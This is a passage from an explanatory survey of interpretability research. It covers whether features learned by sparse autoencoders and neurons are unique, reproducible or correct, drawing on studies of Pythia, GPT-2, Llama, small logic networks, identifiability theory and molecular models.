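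A code that people can read may also be no easier for a network to learn. In *GlossoGen* (2026), language models developed languages over 14 rounds of a cooperative game, and newcomers then had to learn them. Some languages were much easier to pass on than others, but resemblance to English was not the main reason, since both the easy and the difficult languages included some with many English words and some with few. The less English-like languages had worked better for the agents that invented them.

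## Whether the features found in large trained networks are unique

Interpretability researchers study networks that have already learned a task, and they too look for meaningful features without a list of the right ones. Their data are activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes a text or a picture. Reading these numbers one at a time did not seem to work because, as Anthropic (2023) explained, many of a network's individual units, or neurons, respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in terms of a longer list of features.

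### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations $\mathbf{x}$ and computes

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $\mathbf{f}$ is the strength of one feature, and $\sigma$ keeps these strengths from being negative. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. There are usually many more features than activations, so the same activations can be written as a sum of features in many ways. Training chooses among them by minimizing

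$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f}),$$

where $S$ is larger when more features are active. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input. In both designs, the main inductive bias is a preference for explaining each input with only a few features.

The method also assumes that features add up. Suppose a network represents each of the four colored shapes as the sum of a color direction and a shape direction. Features for match and its absence, which switch on and off, could not then replace the features for red and green. Switching match off would have to turn the red square into the green square by adding the step from red to green, but it would also have to turn the green circle into the red circle by adding the opposite step. Additivity therefore rules out match here, but only because the network already represents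 color and shape as separate directions.

### Same data, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether the features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on chance. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the activations of a small language model, Pythia 160M, over 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Both had 32,768 features and saw the same activations in the same order. Only the random seed for their initial weights differed.

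An algorithm then matched each feature of one autoencoder with a feature of the other so that the matched directions were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows directions up to about 46 degrees apart, although two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

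By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on a larger language model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Even among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

These percentages depend on the settings. Overlap fell when the autoencoders had more features or when more features were active at once, and it rose with longer training. Overlap was higher between autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than between TopK ones. Earlier studies of autoencoders with a sparsity penalty had found over 90 percent overlap on GPT-2, though with fewer features.

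Many of the features that appeared in only one run were easy to interpret. An automated system described each feature and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. One feature with no close counterpart in the other run was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. It scored 0.87, compared with an average of 0.72. Shared features scored higher on average, though.

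Paulo and Belrose attribute this disagreement to training getting stuck in different local optima. The 2019 theorem does not explain it, because the theorem concerns solutions that even unlimited data cannot distinguish. If training always reached the best solution, different seeds might give the same features. The variation is closer to the seed dependence of the VAEs, and it similarly means that a single run does not give a reliable inventory of features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) holds that an autoencoder's functional behavior does not guarantee reproducible features, so good performance does not show that runs agree.

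### More features, different features

The number of features also affects what they stand for. Suppose there are three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can use one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An autoencoder with nine features can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The preference for few active features therefore favors a single *blue square* feature over separate *blue* and *square* features once there are enough features to cover every combination.

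This is also true of a penalty on the total strength of the features. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the total is 2, but a single feature pointing along their sum can represent both with a strength of only about 1.41.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for this effect in eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They first moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Features that improved reconstruction had added something new, while those that made it worse mostly duplicated what the smaller autoencoder already had.

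Larger autoencoders contained new features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure." When this feature was active, reconstruction error was 22 percent higher than on other inputs for the smallest autoencoder, and 13 percent higher for the second-smallest, which had the feature.

Other features in the larger autoencoders seemed to combine several from the smaller ones. To test this, Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 decoder directions of one autoencoder and trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, to reconstruct them. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with *E*, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the original feature from five candidates 73 percent of the time,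 compared with 20 percent by chance. But the parts accounted for only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size that suits the task. The parts they found are not a definitive list either, because they also chose the second autoencoder's size and trained it to keep few features active. *Einstein* and *scientist* both correctly describe the same activations, at different levels of detail.

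### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Some researchers want to know which features a network uses and also how it computes its answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation of a network's computation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or," which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For the four colored shapes, this means detecting the absence of match. The network was small enough for them to check every possible explanation.

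One approach began with a search for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer after the rest has been removed. The search found 85 circuits. Each neuron in a circuit was then assigned a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and an interpretation counted as valid if its assignments fit the neurons' activations. Each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total across all the circuits.

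The other approach starts with an algorithm. "Exclusive or" can be computed as "A or B, but not both," or as "A without B, or B without A," and each version has different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues searched for groups of neurons that behaved like these steps. They replaced a group's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. With two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match steps to groups of neurons that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

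As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced this number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

This ambiguity has a different source from the ambiguity in sparse autoencoders. The researchers are explaining a single network and know all its weights, but their tests are too weak to select one explanation. The task also makes the tests easy to pass, since two binary inputs have only four combinations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not limited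 to logic functions.

### Individual neurons

A learned list of features would be less necessary if a network's own neurons had clear meanings. The architecture gives some reason to expect this, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its own input, separately from the others. Reordering the neurons, along with their connections, leaves the network's behavior unchanged, but rotating their activations so that each new coordinate mixes several neurons generally changes it. The neurons' axes are therefore special, much as separate noise for each coordinate makes the axes special in a VAE.

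In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these had one main job, another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how much weight weak activations get and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy," then grew to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself." Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs.

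Architecture can greatly affect how interpretable a network's neurons are. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, were easy to interpret. After Cammarata changed the architecture, but not the model's size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of them were. Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. A small version had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. The features' level of detail therefore depends on the size of the network, just as the detail of a sparse autoencoder's features depends on how many it has.

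A neuron's meaning can also look different depending on whether one studies its inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, password cracking and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

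An explanation in terms of clear neurons can still be long. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in one model's expert layers to zero, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from the group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on added loss to 23 models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38 percent in the smallest to 22 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

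Neurons are also only one part of a language model. The residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, does not apply a separate nonlinear function to each coordinate. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into the neurons, partly because packing them in everywhere would cause too much interference. Leask and colleagues trained their GPT-2 autoencoders on the residual stream, so interpretable neurons would not determine which features to look for there.

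### Consistent features and correct features

The neuron studies mainly test whether people can understand a network's units, while Paulo and Belrose tested whether a second run finds the same ones. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a second run gives the same result from whether that result is correct. Locatello, who led the 2019 study, is a coauthor.

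They call a representation *statistically identifiable* if every optimal training run gives the same result, up to some simple transformation and a small error $\epsilon$. If $f$ and $f'$ are the representations from two runs, there must be an allowed transformation $h$ with

$$\|f - h \circ f'\| \le \epsilon.$$

The transformation might be a rotation, for example, or just a reordering of the coordinates with some signs flipped. A representation is *structurally identifiable* if every optimal run recovers the hidden variables $u$ that produced the data:

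$$\|h \circ f - u\| \le \epsilon.$$

The 2019 setting is the special case of the second definition in which the hidden variables are independent. The disc example showed that a learner can be consistent without being correct.

Consistency requires weaker assumptions. Nelson and colleagues proved that it holds approximately, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, if all optimal runs produce the same outputs and the decoder nearly preserves small distances. If the decoder stretches or shrinks these distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, the error is at most

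$$\epsilon = c_D\,\Delta\,\sqrt{2L + L^2},$$

where $c_D$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. When $L$ is 0, the error disappears, for the same reason that two locally isometric descriptions can differ only by a rigid motion. Reducing $L$ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound only about three times smaller. Linear ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation. To prove that the result is also correct, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that the true process nearly preserves distances too, that the hidden variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

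They also compared independently trained networks with the same design and data. For two Pythia language models, the average difference between representations was 0.219 on their scale when they only matched individual coordinates, and 0.150 when they also rotated one representation. Applying ICA to each model separately reduced the difference to 0.202, which is a quarter of the improvement from the best rotation. For image models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, ICA achieved nearly 60 percent of that improvement. Two networks can therefore organize information in much the same way overall even when their individual coordinates don't match.

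One test of whether ICA finds the correct factors applied it to ordinary autoencoders trained on images with known factors. The table shows how well each coordinate encoded a single factor, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
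| autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

ICA helped most on Shapes3D and hardly at all on MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robot arm. The team used labels to choose the settings, so these are best-case results for every method.

Nobody has such labels for most large networks. Nelson and colleagues instead tested whether ICA made the representation in a model of cell images more useful. Classifiers had to detect whether cells had undergone a genetic change, using images from experimental plates absent from training. The classifiers did better with ICA than with the original coordinates or a random rotation for all six genes tested. For the gene MTOR, the score was 0.705 with ICA, 0.679 with a random rotation and 0.663 with the original coordinates, where 0.5 is chance. This shows that the choice of axes matters for the task, but not that the ICA axes are the true biological factors.

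Neither definition requires features to match human concepts. The disc's alternative pair could be both consistent and correct, though nobody has a name for its two numbers. The Supreme Court feature is easy to name but did not reappear with another seed. A good description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that another run would find it.

### Training objective, architecture and data

Nelson and colleagues compared networks with the same training objective. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) varied the objective, architecture and data across ten models that predict molecular properties, and examined how easily one can separate a molecule's composition (which atoms it contains) from its geometry (how they are arranged).

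Steier first subtracted from each representation everything that a linear formula could predict from composition, then used a second linear formula to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap from the remainder. This gap is the energy difference between a molecule's highest filled and lowest empty electron orbitals. The table gives the prediction's $R^2$, where 1 is perfect.

| Architecture | Training objective | Training data | $R^2$ |
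|---|---|---|---|
| PaiNN | orbital gap | small molecules | 0.53 |
| PaiNN | energy | small molecules | 0.31 |
| MACE | orbital gap | small molecules | 0.44 |
| MACE | energy | small molecules | 0.08 |
| MACE | energy and forces | millions of varied structures | 0.36 |

Steier concludes that the objective matters most and that varied data can partly make up for a less suitable one. Architecture mattered too. Among the models trained to predict energy from small molecules, PaiNN scored 0.23 higher than MACE, about as much as PaiNN gained from the change of objective.

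The size of the objective's effect is not very surprising, because the models were tested on the same property that the highest-scoring ones had learned to predict. Steier chose this overlap deliberately. The study cites the 2019 theorem as a reason to examine what encourages separation, but does not test the theorem, because it starts with two known factors and models trained on labels. Its result is closer to that of Kuciński and colleagues' scrambled-label experiment, where the rewarded features determined what the agents' symbols stood for.
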